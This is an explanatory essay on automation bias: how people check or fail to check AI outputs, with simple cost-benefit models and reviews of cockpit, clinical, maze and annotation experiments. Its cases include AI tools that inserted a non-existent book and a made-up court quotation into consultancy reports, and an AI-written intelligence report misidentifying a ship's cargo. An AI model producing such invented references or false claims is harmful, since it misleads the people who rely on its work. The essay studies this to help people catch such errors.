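# Who lets AI mistakes through: expertise, time pressure and the cost of checking

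## How an AI mistake gets into finished work

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft reports, read scans or write code catch some of its mistakes and deliver the rest. Error propagation occurs when an AI's mistake ends up in the work a person delivers. How much of it occurs depends on the AI, the person and the circumstances, especially how much the person knows, how little time they have, and how much effort it takes to check or correct an output. Researchers call such a condition a moderator if it makes an effect larger or smaller, here the effect of a wrong suggestion on the final work. Suppose wrong suggestions raise the share of bad answers from 10% to 40% among novices, but only from 10% to 20% among experts. Expertise then moderates the effect. A deadline that raised everyone's share of bad answers by ten percentage points, with or without the AI, would not be a moderator,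 because it would leave the effect of a wrong suggestion unchanged.

Deloitte's Australian firm provided a fairly ordinary example in 2025. It wrote a 237-page report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it online in July. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at Sydney University, with a book that does not exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, had never heard of the book and found its title absurd, so he alerted the press. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report to help the Australian* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Deloitte then replaced the report with a version that removed the references to non-existent works and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, and disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system. Deloitte agreed to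 refund the last instalment of its fee but maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. It confirmed that some references were wrong and disclosed that it had used AI, but Rudge's conclusion that the AI caused the errors is an inference, though a likely one.

KPMG withdrew a report in June 2026, after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, attributes the errors to AI. In both cases, outsiders exposed the mistakes and hardly had to check anything, because Rudge knew his colleague's field and UBS knew how it used AI.

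Nobody at Deloitte who handled the draft removed the invented book, and outsiders cannot tell why. Perhaps nobody looked it up. Someone may have read the reference and seen nothing odd about it, or had doubts but left it in because the report was due.

### Three steps between the draft and the delivered document

A small model keeps these possibilities apart. It is a simplification made for explanation, and its numbers are invented. Take a draft that contains some AI mistakes. With probability *k* the person checks the passage where a given mistake sits. If they check, the check reveals the mistake with probability *d*. If they have seen the mistake, they correct it with probability *r*. A mistake disappears only if all three things happen, so:

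share of mistakes that pass = 1 − *k* · *d* · *r*

If *k* is 0.5, *d* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.9, then out of 100 mistakes the person checks 50, recognises 40 and corrects 36. The other 64 stay in the finished document. People sometimes leave a mistake they have recognised, since replacing a wrong figure may also mean redoing a chart and the two paragraphs that depend on it.

If a deadline halves *k*, the share of mistakes that get checked, the expert checks 25 of the 100 mistakes, recognises 20 and corrects 18, so 82% pass. A novice working on the same draft without a deadline checks 50, but *d*, the share of checked mistakes that are recognised, is 0.4 instead of 0.8. The novice therefore also recognises 20 and corrects 18, and 82% pass again. A client who counts the errors in the delivered document cannot tell the rushed expert from the unhurried novice. To tell them apart, somebody has to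 observe the steps in between, for instance by logging whether the person opened the source.

If the rushed expert gets enough time to check everything, *k* rises to 1 and the share of mistakes that pass falls to 28%. More checking does little for the novice, who often can't recognize a mistake and still lets 64% through when checking everything.

This formula simplifies real conditions. A deadline probably makes checks hastier as well as rarer, so it lowers both *d* and *k*. The formula also multiplies averages, which works only if people check the hard mistakes as often as the easy ones. Suppose half of the mistakes are glaring (*d* = 1) and half are subtle (*d* = 0.6), which leaves the average at 0.8. A person lets 55% of all mistakes through if they spend all their checking on the glaring half, and 73% if they spend it all on the subtle half. The formula gives 64% in both cases because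 the averages are the same.

When finished work passes to someone else, any mistake in it can pass into their work too. In the spring of 2026, according to unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot that combined public and secret intelligence and misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026) notes that military officials tend to trust reports of this kind. Officers believed that the ship was carrying materials for nuclear weapons, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes aircraft already in the air when officials found out that the claim was false. They caught the mistake in time to stop the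 operation, but only after the report containing it had been sent out.

If a second reader also missed 64% of mistakes, independently of the first, about 41% (0.64 × 0.64) would get past both. But the second reader's check is unlikely to be independent, because they have some reason to assume that the first reader did the checking, and a clean, standard format doesn't discourage that assumption. An experiment from research on cockpit automation tested whether adding a second person helped and found no benefit.

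### Automation bias, from cockpits to clinics

That research gave the subject its central concept, automation bias, which is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes a more formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. They wrote that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the cue instead of looking carefully for themselves.

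Two kinds of error follow. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output without verifying it, or in spite of evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system failed to flag it. Anyone who passed along the reference to the non-existent law book made an error of commission. A lawyer makes an error of omission if they rely on an AI summary that leaves out a contract's penalty clause and so never warn the client. Omissions are hard to fit into the three-step chain because the page contains nothing suspicious to check. In this example, *k* is the chance that the lawyer goes to the contract unprompted.

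Airlines and regulators introduced cockpit automation to reduce human error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes five studies of the new errors that came with automation. In the first, 80 undergraduates worked through eight simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and for another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

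Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka also reports the share of correct responses on these events as 65% with the aid and 97% without it. A mean of 2.44 misses would make the first figure 59%, but the gap is wide either way. Students without the aid saw nearly all of these events, so the events were not hard to see, and the difference is evidence of a bias. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives; 23% followed all six, and only one student followed none.

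Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The same pattern recurs in later research. A tool can improve the average while introducing mistakes that its users would not have made alone, which is one reason the problem is easy to miss.

The number of wrong directives students followed is ambiguous in the same way as the number of errors in a delivered document. A student may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen it and followed the aid anyway. Skitka considered both explanations possible and designed further studies to distinguish them.

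Her second study tested whether adding a second person reduces errors. It had 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as individuals did. Displaying the word "Verify" with every directive made no difference, and neither did telling participants beforehand that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error to them lowered the number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the study did not test a colleague who was free to concentrate on checking, though most colleagues have other work too.

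Medical researchers have studied the question in clinical decision support, software that gives doctors alerts, readings or recommendations. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues studied it where doctors order medicines by computer. A pooled analysis by Lyell and Coiera from the same year covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs. It found that wrong output from such systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%.

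### How to measure what gets through

The most direct measure is the overreliance rate, the share of wrong AI suggestions that a person accepts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use overreliance in this sense in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In an experiment where the whole task is to accept or replace the suggestion, the rate equals 1 − *k* · *d* · *r*. It has to be reported alongside a count of overcorrection, which means changing or rejecting an AI output that was right, because someone who rejects everything has an overreliance rate of zero but gets nothing out of the tool. Vasconcelos and colleagues call the failure to accept a correct output underreliance.

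Neither measure shows what the person would have answered alone, so researchers collect a first judgment before showing the AI's. A negative consultation occurs when a correct first judgment becomes wrong after wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. They scored an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. The AI improved the estimates overall, but about 7% of the AI-aided assessments were negative consultations. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of the reversals may not be due to the AI, since a person who estimates the same image twice, weeks apart, can land on different sides of the threshold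 without any help.

The 7% figure is low partly because it is a share of all AI-aided assessments, including the many in which the AI was right. In an invented example, an AI advises a person on 100 cases and is wrong in 20. The person's own first answer was right in 12 of those 20, and they switch to the AI's wrong answer in 6. Their first answer was wrong in the other 8, and they end up with the AI's answer in 6 of those. The rate of negative consultations, as Rosbach and colleagues count it, is 6 out of 100, or 6%. The overreliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Both rates describe the same person's work on the same cases, so comparing one study's 7% with another's 60% doesn't show which group was more careless.

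For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice they receive. It is 0 if they don't move and 1 if they adopt the advised figure. If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI's figure is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5. In the literature that Rosbach and colleagues review, people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI in a 2022 study moved 54% of the way.

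Moving halfway toward advice is generally sensible if the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, so a high weight shows an error spreading only where the advice was wrong. Even a low weight can do harm near a threshold. If the pathologist had moved only a fifth of the way, to 28%, a correct "below 25%" would still have become a wrong "above". The formula gives values below 0 when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it, and researchers often clip these values, which can distort the average. It gives no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. The measure therefore misses every case of false confirmation, in which the AI repeats the person's own mistake and so makes it look confirmed.

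### Automation bias with current AI

The aviation and prescribing studies mostly concerned systems with narrow outputs, such as an alert or a gauge reading, whereas a chatbot writes whole paragraphs. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that generative models may make automation bias more likely, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. This is plausible, but none of the studies in the review tested it directly.

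There is stronger evidence that automation bias persists with new AI tools. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, reaches this conclusion and notes that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It cites findings from medical diagnosis and from everyday writing, where a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. The strength and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. The report also notes that independent researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In the largest experiment it describes, with 2,784 participants on an annotation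 task, people were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

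## How people decide whether to check an AI's answer

People in the annotation experiment who corrected less when correcting took extra effort may have weighed that effort against what a correction would achieve. If so, *k*, the chance that someone checks a passage, depends on how much effort a check takes and how much good it is likely to do, rather than being a fixed trait of the person.

### When a check is worth its cost

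Let *p* be the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. As before, *d* is the chance that a check reveals a mistake. *L* is the loss if the mistake gets through, and *c* is the verification cost, which is the time, effort or money it takes to find out whether the output is right.

Someone who accepts the output unchecked has an expected loss of *p* · *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* whatever happens, and still suffers the loss if the AI is wrong and the check misses it, which has probability *p* · (1 − *d*). Checking is the better option when

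*c* + *p* · (1 − *d*) · *L* < *p* · *L*

which simplifies to

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*

In an invented example, the AI is wrong one time in ten, a check reveals 80% of mistakes, and a mistake costs £50. A check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × £50 = £4. If the person's time is worth £1 a minute, that justifies up to four minutes of checking. The table changes one or two of these values at a time.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Value of a minute | Longest check that pays |
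|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.8 | £50 | £1 | 4 minutes |
| Deadline doubles the value of time | 0.1 | 0.8 | £50 | £2 | 2 minutes |
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.3 | £50 | £1 | 1.5 minutes |
| Novice with the same deadline | 0.1 | 0.3 | £50 | £2 | 45 seconds |
| Person who thinks the AI errs once in 100 | 0.01 | 0.8 | £50 | £1 | 24 seconds |
| Person who bears a tenth of the loss | 0.1 | 0.8 | £5 | £1 | 24 seconds |

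A check that takes three minutes pays in the starting case and in none of the others.

Effort affects the decision through *c*. A link to the exact page of a source shortens a check, and may also raise *d* because the reader lands on the right sentence. A deadline makes each minute more valuable and probably lowers *d*, since a hurried reader finds fewer errors. If *d* dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, the two minutes in the table would fall to one.

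The effect of expertise is harder to predict. Experts usually have a higher *d* and need less time per check, and both favour checking. But experience also changes their estimate of *p*. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court rulings will check every citation, while a radiologist who has watched a tool get hundreds of scans right may come to underestimate *p*. The rule doesn't show which effect is larger. It does imply that novices have the least reason to check, because they are the least likely to notice a mistake.

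The rule also leaves out the cost of replacing wrong outputs and the cost of rejecting correct ones, or overcorrection. If replacing a wrong output takes £10 of work, a caught mistake saves £40 instead of £50, and the expected saving from a check falls from £4 to £3.20. Overcorrection can cost more than that. If checking leads the person to reject 5% of correct outputs, and each such rejection also costs £50, the expected cost of every check rises by 0.9 × 0.05 × £50 = £2.25. This is more than half of what the check is worth to the person in the starting case and more than it is worth to the novice.

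Sometimes the only way to check an answer is to do the task again. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for that situation. A person who wants the best result for themselves accepts the AI's answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a person would be right 85% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. The person would pay £1 to avoid the effort of solving the task, and a right answer is worth £10 more than a wrong one. They should then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 75% of the time, including this one, even though their own answer is more likely to be right. The person knows exactly how accurate the AI is, but five extra percentage points of accuracy are worth only 50p to them, less than the £1 of effort.

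### How long to keep looking

The rule assumes that a person either completes a check or skips it entirely. In practice, people can stop at any point, and they usually find more in the first minute than in the tenth. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of having found an existing mistake after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find it.

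With a *κ* of 2.5 minutes, four minutes of looking reveal about 80% of mistakes, as in the starting case. Yet someone who looks for the full four minutes gains nothing. They spend £4 on the check and expect to lose another £1 from mistakes they miss, and the total of £5 is what they would have lost by never looking. The four minutes were a ceiling. In Lijo's model the best time to stop is

*V* = *κ* · ln(*p* / *p*†), where *p*† = *κ* / (*L* − correction cost)

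with all costs in minutes. If *p* is below *p*†, the best check is no check. With free corrections, the starting case has a *p*† of 2.5/50 = 5% and a best stopping time of about 1.7 minutes. The person then finds half of the mistakes, at a total expected cost of about £4.23.

If a deadline doubles the value of time, the £50 loss is worth only 25 minutes of time, *p*† rises to 10%, and the best amount of checking falls to zero. A check that revealed 80% of mistakes in under two minutes would still be worthwhile, but this person has no such check. A deadline can therefore stop people from checking at all, rather than just making them check for less time.

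The formula implies that, as long as *p* stays above *p*†, a person who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the best length of time delivers the same share of faulty work, *p*†. When the AI gets better, they check less, so they finish sooner but their work is no more accurate.

Misjudging an AI's reliability wastes time, and overestimating it wastes more than underestimating it. In Lijo's own example, *κ* is five minutes, a repair takes ten, and a mistake that gets through means a loss of 600. Someone who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 once the extra mistakes are counted. Someone who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven. These figures depend on the assumed search curve. With other curves, the share of faulty work no longer stays constant, though trusting the AI more still never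 leads to more checking. Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer whose instructions stated the costs explicitly, so the experiment doesn't directly show how people behave.

### When someone else pays for the mistake

When a person decides whether to check, *L* is the part of the loss they expect to bear themselves. In the table's last row, the worker bears a tenth of a £50 loss and has reason to check for 24 seconds, while the client, who bears the other £45, would want up to 3.6 minutes. They can therefore disagree about whether the worker was careless even if they agree about the AI, the task and the price of time.

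*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap. The worker can do a task by hand, hand it to the AI, or hand it to the AI and check the result. The gain from checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of noticing, times what the worker gains from redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. This is the same rule, except that it also accounts for the effort of redoing the task and the chance that the redo fails. The employer values success and failure differently from the worker. In the paper's illustrative settings, the difference between a success and a failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also subtracts only 30% of the worker's effort.

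In this model, the employer can end up worse off than before the AI arrived, even though the worker has no biases. Workers who are poor at spotting AI mistakes delegate tasks that they would have done better by hand, because delegating takes them so much less effort. A more capable AI can enlarge this group by making it tempting to delegate. Behaviour also changes abruptly with checking skill, so of two workers with nearly the same skill, one may check every output and the other none. If the employer can see whether workers check, paying them to do so shifts more of them towards checking. A time limit makes them less likely to check.

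The paper applies the model to records of one clinician who read 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. Fitted to these results, the model implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's mistakes. The drop from 17 cases to 15 could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model, not as a test of it.

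### Checking as a way of learning about the AI

So far we have treated *p* as known, but people have to learn it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) assumes that people check more often when the assistant seems less reliable, unless the task forces them to check anyway. According to the paper, this part of the theory would be refuted if people who rated the assistant as less reliable did not check more when checking was optional.

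Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, puts learning into a computer simulation. Four hundred simulated agents face 100 tasks each. For every task, an agent solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer, or verifies it. Each option has a value:

- Solving alone is worth the agent's own chance of success minus the effort.
- Accepting is worth the answer's expected quality, as the agent sees it, minus a small cost of using the AI.
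- Verifying is worth as much as accepting, plus the chance of repairing wrong or half-right answers, minus the cost of the check.

To decide whether to accept or verify an answer, agents again compare *p* · *d* · *L* with *c*, with an extra term for half-right answers. They usually choose the most valuable option, but sometimes choose another. Then they update their belief about the AI. Agents who verified learn how good the answer was, while those who accepted get a weaker and more favorable impression. An agent that has stopped checking is therefore unlikely to discover that it should start again.

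In some runs, Biswas also made accepting more attractive to agents whose neighbours had just accepted without checking. Agents verified in 29% of choices without this social pull and in 0.2% at its strongest setting. At a medium setting they verified in 4%, and cutting the cost of a check to a quarter raised that only to 12%. Making checks visible, so that agents copied those too, raised the share to 100%.

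Biswas calls the model a theoretical tool and did not fit it to data on human behaviour, so it isn't evidence about people. The social pull is an assumption, so the simulation can show what would follow if colleagues' habits mattered this much, but not whether they do. The comparison of remedies also isn't quite fair, because the pull towards visible checking was more than three times as strong as the pull towards visible acceptance. Still, the simulation suggests a gap in the simple rule, because someone who looks only at *p*, *d*, *L* and *c* for a single person would expect easy checks to help more than they do here.

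### Five experiments with mazes

In five experiments published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit idea on 731 paid online participants. Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze out of four possibilities, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

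Participants first practised with feedback and saw the AI make mistakes, then worked without feedback. One group did 30 easy and medium mazes, and the AI's suggestion was wrong in six of them. The group with hard mazes did 15, so each person's overreliance rate was based on about three wrong suggestions.

In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake. Tracing the path takes much less work than solving a hard maze, but only slightly less than solving an easy one. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore predicted that the highlighted path would reduce overreliance on the AI in medium and hard mazes but not in easy ones.

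The second study replaced the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which people had to match to the maze step by step. In the fourth, each participant earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

| Comparison | Difference in overreliance (95% interval) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only: medium minus easy mazes | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | Confirmed |
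| Easy mazes: suggestion only minus highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | No difference expected, none found |
| Medium mazes: suggestion only minus highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | Failed |
| Hard mazes: suggestion only minus highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | Confirmed |
| Medium mazes: written minus highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | Confirmed |
| Hard mazes: written minus highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | Confirmed |
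| Hard mazes: 1 cent minus 50 cents | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | Confirmed |
| Hard mazes, payment study: suggestion only minus highlighted path | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | Confirmed |

The paper doesn't state the scale of these estimates. They can't be percentage points, because one interval in the third study runs up to 154. They are most likely differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of accepting are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of not accepting, and lowering their logarithm by 1.74 divides the odds by about 5.7. For a hypothetical participant with a 60% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, the highlighted path would lower that chance to about 21%, and the higher payment would lower it to about 37%.

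Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to have an effect on medium mazes, but they found no clear effect. They suggest these mazes may not have been hard enough. They also expected the path's effect on hard mazes to depend on people's need for cognition, a personality score for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The estimated interaction was 0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49, which is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction.

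The easy-maze result is also weak evidence of no difference, because its interval includes 1.74, the estimate for hard mazes. Highlighting could therefore help just as much on easy mazes. The claim that explanations help more on harder tasks rests on one clear effect and two unclear ones.

The third study was exploratory and tested how far overreliance can fall. It added 31 participants. Sixteen saw a path that stopped wherever the AI went through a wall, and 15 saw a path that turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion. The interval runs to 154 because a rate of zero is infinitely low on a log-odds scale. The group was small and the blue line made the mistake fairly obvious, but the result is still evidence against the idea that some overreliance always remains. The first three studies share most of their participants, so they are not three independent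 confirmations.

In the fifth study, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the AI's path as well for fewer credits. The offer rose or fell after each choice until the person found both options about equally good. This method, which psychologists call effort discounting, measures how much people will pay to avoid effort. People gave up 18.6 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions (interval 9.5 to 27.8), and 17.0 more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones (5.2 to 28.7). On medium mazes, 18.6 credits were worth just under two cents. The study shows that people will pay to avoid effort, a premise of the cost-benefit account, but it doesn't show that they accept wrong answers for that reason.

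The paper's appendix mentions two earlier studies with similar predictions, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text. The team saw no large effect and stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants. They think that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and many participants did report skimming. That may well be right, but the clear results still come from a maze task chosen after the Wikipedia task had shown no large effect. Mazes are also unusual in that a correct explanation proves the answer and a wrong one visibly breaks a rule.

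Other evidence on rewards is mixed. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's answer available for each. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group, but some participants earned part of it as a bonus for solving images correctly by themselves. A bonus that applied only where the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved results, but a flat bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. In the large annotation experiment, bonuses made no detectable difference.

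### Choice or bias

Earlier researchers had mostly treated overreliance as a bias. On this account, people accept an AI's answer by default because they think quickly and intuitively unless something makes them slow down. The answer on the screen anchors their later thinking, and the mere presence of an explanation raises their trust. Consistent with this account, interfaces that interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation, reduce overreliance, but they also make people reject more correct suggestions.

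If acceptance is a choice, people should accept fewer wrong suggestions when checking takes less effort, when mistakes have worse consequences, or when they learn that the AI errs often. Nearly everyone should check when it takes almost no effort and the stakes are high. If acceptance is a bias, much of it should remain even then, and payment should matter less than interruptions and training.

The maze results support the choice account, at least against the strong version of the bias account, in which overreliance is inevitable. The choice account can also explain Skitka's flight simulations, which seem to support bias. Her students followed most of the wrong directives, even though they only had to glance at gauges that they knew to be right. However, they were also steering with a joystick, so every glance took some attention, and no passengers were on board. The choice account can therefore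 say that *c* was higher than it looked and *L* was close to zero. It also fits the failure of the "Verify" prompts, since a prompt changes neither *c* nor *L*.

If nobody has measured how hard an answer is to check, that difficulty can explain almost any result after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues use unmeasured difficulty to explain their results on medium mazes, their abandoned Wikipedia studies and other teams' null results. A stricter test would measure beforehand how long a check takes and how often it succeeds, then use these numbers to predict who will check.

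The accounts also overlap more than their labels suggest. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the weighing of costs and benefits as subconscious, and the maze results would look the same if people accepted answers out of habit but did so less when the reward rose. Both accounts may also be right about different steps. The effort of checking may determine whether someone checks at all (*k*), while the AI's answer influences what they see when they do (*d*).

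Eye tracking helps separate these steps, which can't be told apart from the final answer alone. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) ran two experiments in which students looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. A simulated AI indicated whether each mould was faulty, and in half of each experiment it also drew a box around the supposed fault. Sometimes the AI was right that a mould was faulty but boxed an intact area. Many participants then looked inside the box, found nothing wrong, and declared the mould fine. On average, participants spent less time searching the rest of the picture than in the half without boxes, and they looked at the real fault less often.

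These participants checked the AI's answers and also overruled it, which is hard to describe as blind trust. Müller and colleagues consider that the participants may have been "not irrational but simply economic", because looking into a box is quicker than searching a whole mould. The box made checking quicker but worse. That couldn't happen in the mazes, where tracing the highlighted path always exposed a wrong suggestion.

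### How much checking would be right

Someone's reliance can be called excessive only if we know how much checking would have been right. Müller and colleagues take this point from research on how operators monitor automated systems, particularly Moray and Inagaki (2000). An operator who can't watch every instrument at once will miss some events even with the best possible checking schedule, so a missed event doesn't prove that the operator was complacent.

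The same holds for the overreliance rate. In the starting case with gradual checking, the best policy was to check for 1.7 minutes and let half of the AI's mistakes through. The best overreliance rate was therefore 50%, and a person with a rate of 20% would be wasting time. The best rate also depends on how often the AI errs. In Lijo's example, it is about 8% when the AI errs in 10% of cases and 42% when it errs in 2%. When the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of cases, the best rate is 100%, because checking is no longer worthwhile. A rising overreliance rate can therefore mean that people are getting careless or that they have noticed an improvement in the AI.

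Participants in the maze studies earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, and had learned in practice that the AI was wrong about one time in five. A perfect check was therefore worth roughly ten cents, or 30 seconds of their time, when 50 cents was at stake, and about half a second when one cent was at stake. In the first three studies a correct answer earned nothing extra, so anyone who cared only about money should have accepted every suggestion. People evidently also cared about something else, such as doing the job properly or enjoying the puzzle, since a highlighted path reduced overreliance even without a bonus. Judged against their rate of pay, though, it is hard to say they checked too little.

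An employer who needs correct answers would use a different standard, because the employer's *L* is larger. Researchers who report overreliance usually count every accepted mistake as a failure, which in effect assumes that checking takes no time or effort. This is a reasonable way to measure how many mistakes reach the client, but a poor basis for calling the person who accepted them irrational.

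People can also check or intervene too much. Müller and colleagues cite research in which participants put accuracy first even when the payoffs favoured speed, and other work in which people made a system's results worse by overruling it. They doubt that people should spend much time looking for the one faulty chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI may have missed.

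## What happens when checking or correcting takes more effort

The effort needed to find a mistake (the verification cost) can be very different from the effort needed to fix it (the correction cost). An accountant may need ten minutes to establish that an AI summary gives the wrong profit, but only two seconds to type the right one. A programmer may see at once that an AI-written function is wrong and then spend the afternoon rewriting it.

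People spend effort on checking every output they verify, but they spend effort on correcting only when they reject one. When correcting takes more effort, rejecting an output becomes more work than accepting it, and this can sway someone who has already looked at the evidence. Survey researchers see the same effect when respondents notice that a certain answer leads to extra questions and start giving it less often. In the maze experiments, the highlighted paths reduced only the effort of checking, because they showed that an exit was wrong but left people to find the right one.

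### A price on saying "incorrect"

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, instead varied the effort needed to correct a mistake. This is the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants that the International AI Safety Report describes. The participants were online workers in the United States, and each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a claim above it about one of its figures, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 the rest of its supply chain.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves, which let them decide where the mistakes would be, and they copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made in earlier work on such tables.

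Participants marked each reading as correct or incorrect. A random half also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a reading incorrect. The researchers also randomized whether the first three readings were all correct or all incorrect, and told a random half of the participants that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus. Everyone then judged the same seven readings, four incorrect and three correct, and the results count only these seven.

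Participants who had to type a value rejected fewer readings, accepted more of the wrong ones and overcorrected less. Their verdicts were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% in the other group, or about one extra right verdict for every seven people. In a regression that also controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, they again rejected fewer readings and overcorrected less, but accuracy did not differ between the groups.

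Beck and colleagues rightly call this a weak tendency to save work, but the extra work was also tiny. A participant who had read the table properly only needed to type a few digits. Rewriting a function or redoing an analysis takes far more effort, and this experiment doesn't show whether the effect would grow in proportion.

The scores also count only whether people accepted or rejected a figure, so someone who rejected a wrong figure and then typed another wrong one still got the point. The 68% therefore doesn't show how many values in a finished database would have been correct, which is what a client would care about.

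### How accuracy can survive more accepted mistakes

When objecting takes more effort, people can accept more of the AI's mistakes without becoming less accurate, depending on which objections they drop.

Let *q* be the probability, in the person's own view after looking, that the AI's output is wrong. Assume that accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one both cost *L*, and that replacing a wrong output always fixes it. Accepting then has an expected cost of *q* · *L*. Rejecting costs the correction effort plus (1 − *q*) · *L*. Rejecting is better when

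*q* > 1/2 + correction cost / (2 · *L*)

If corrections are free, the person should reject anything they think is more likely wrong than right. If a correction takes £10 of work and *L* is £50, they should reject only what they are at least 60% sure is wrong. They then drop the objections they are 50% to 60% sure of, which are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose a person reviews 1,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and has such a weak doubt about 100 of the 1,000. If their doubts are well judged, about 55 of those 100 are wrong. When corrections are free, the person rejects all 100, catching 55 mistakes but also rejecting 45 right answers. The £10 cost leads them to accept all 100 instead, which keeps the 45 right answers but lets the 55 mistakes through. They make ten fewer correct decisions in 1,000, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. The overreliance rate rises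 by more than 27 points, because they accept 55 more of the 200 wrong outputs.

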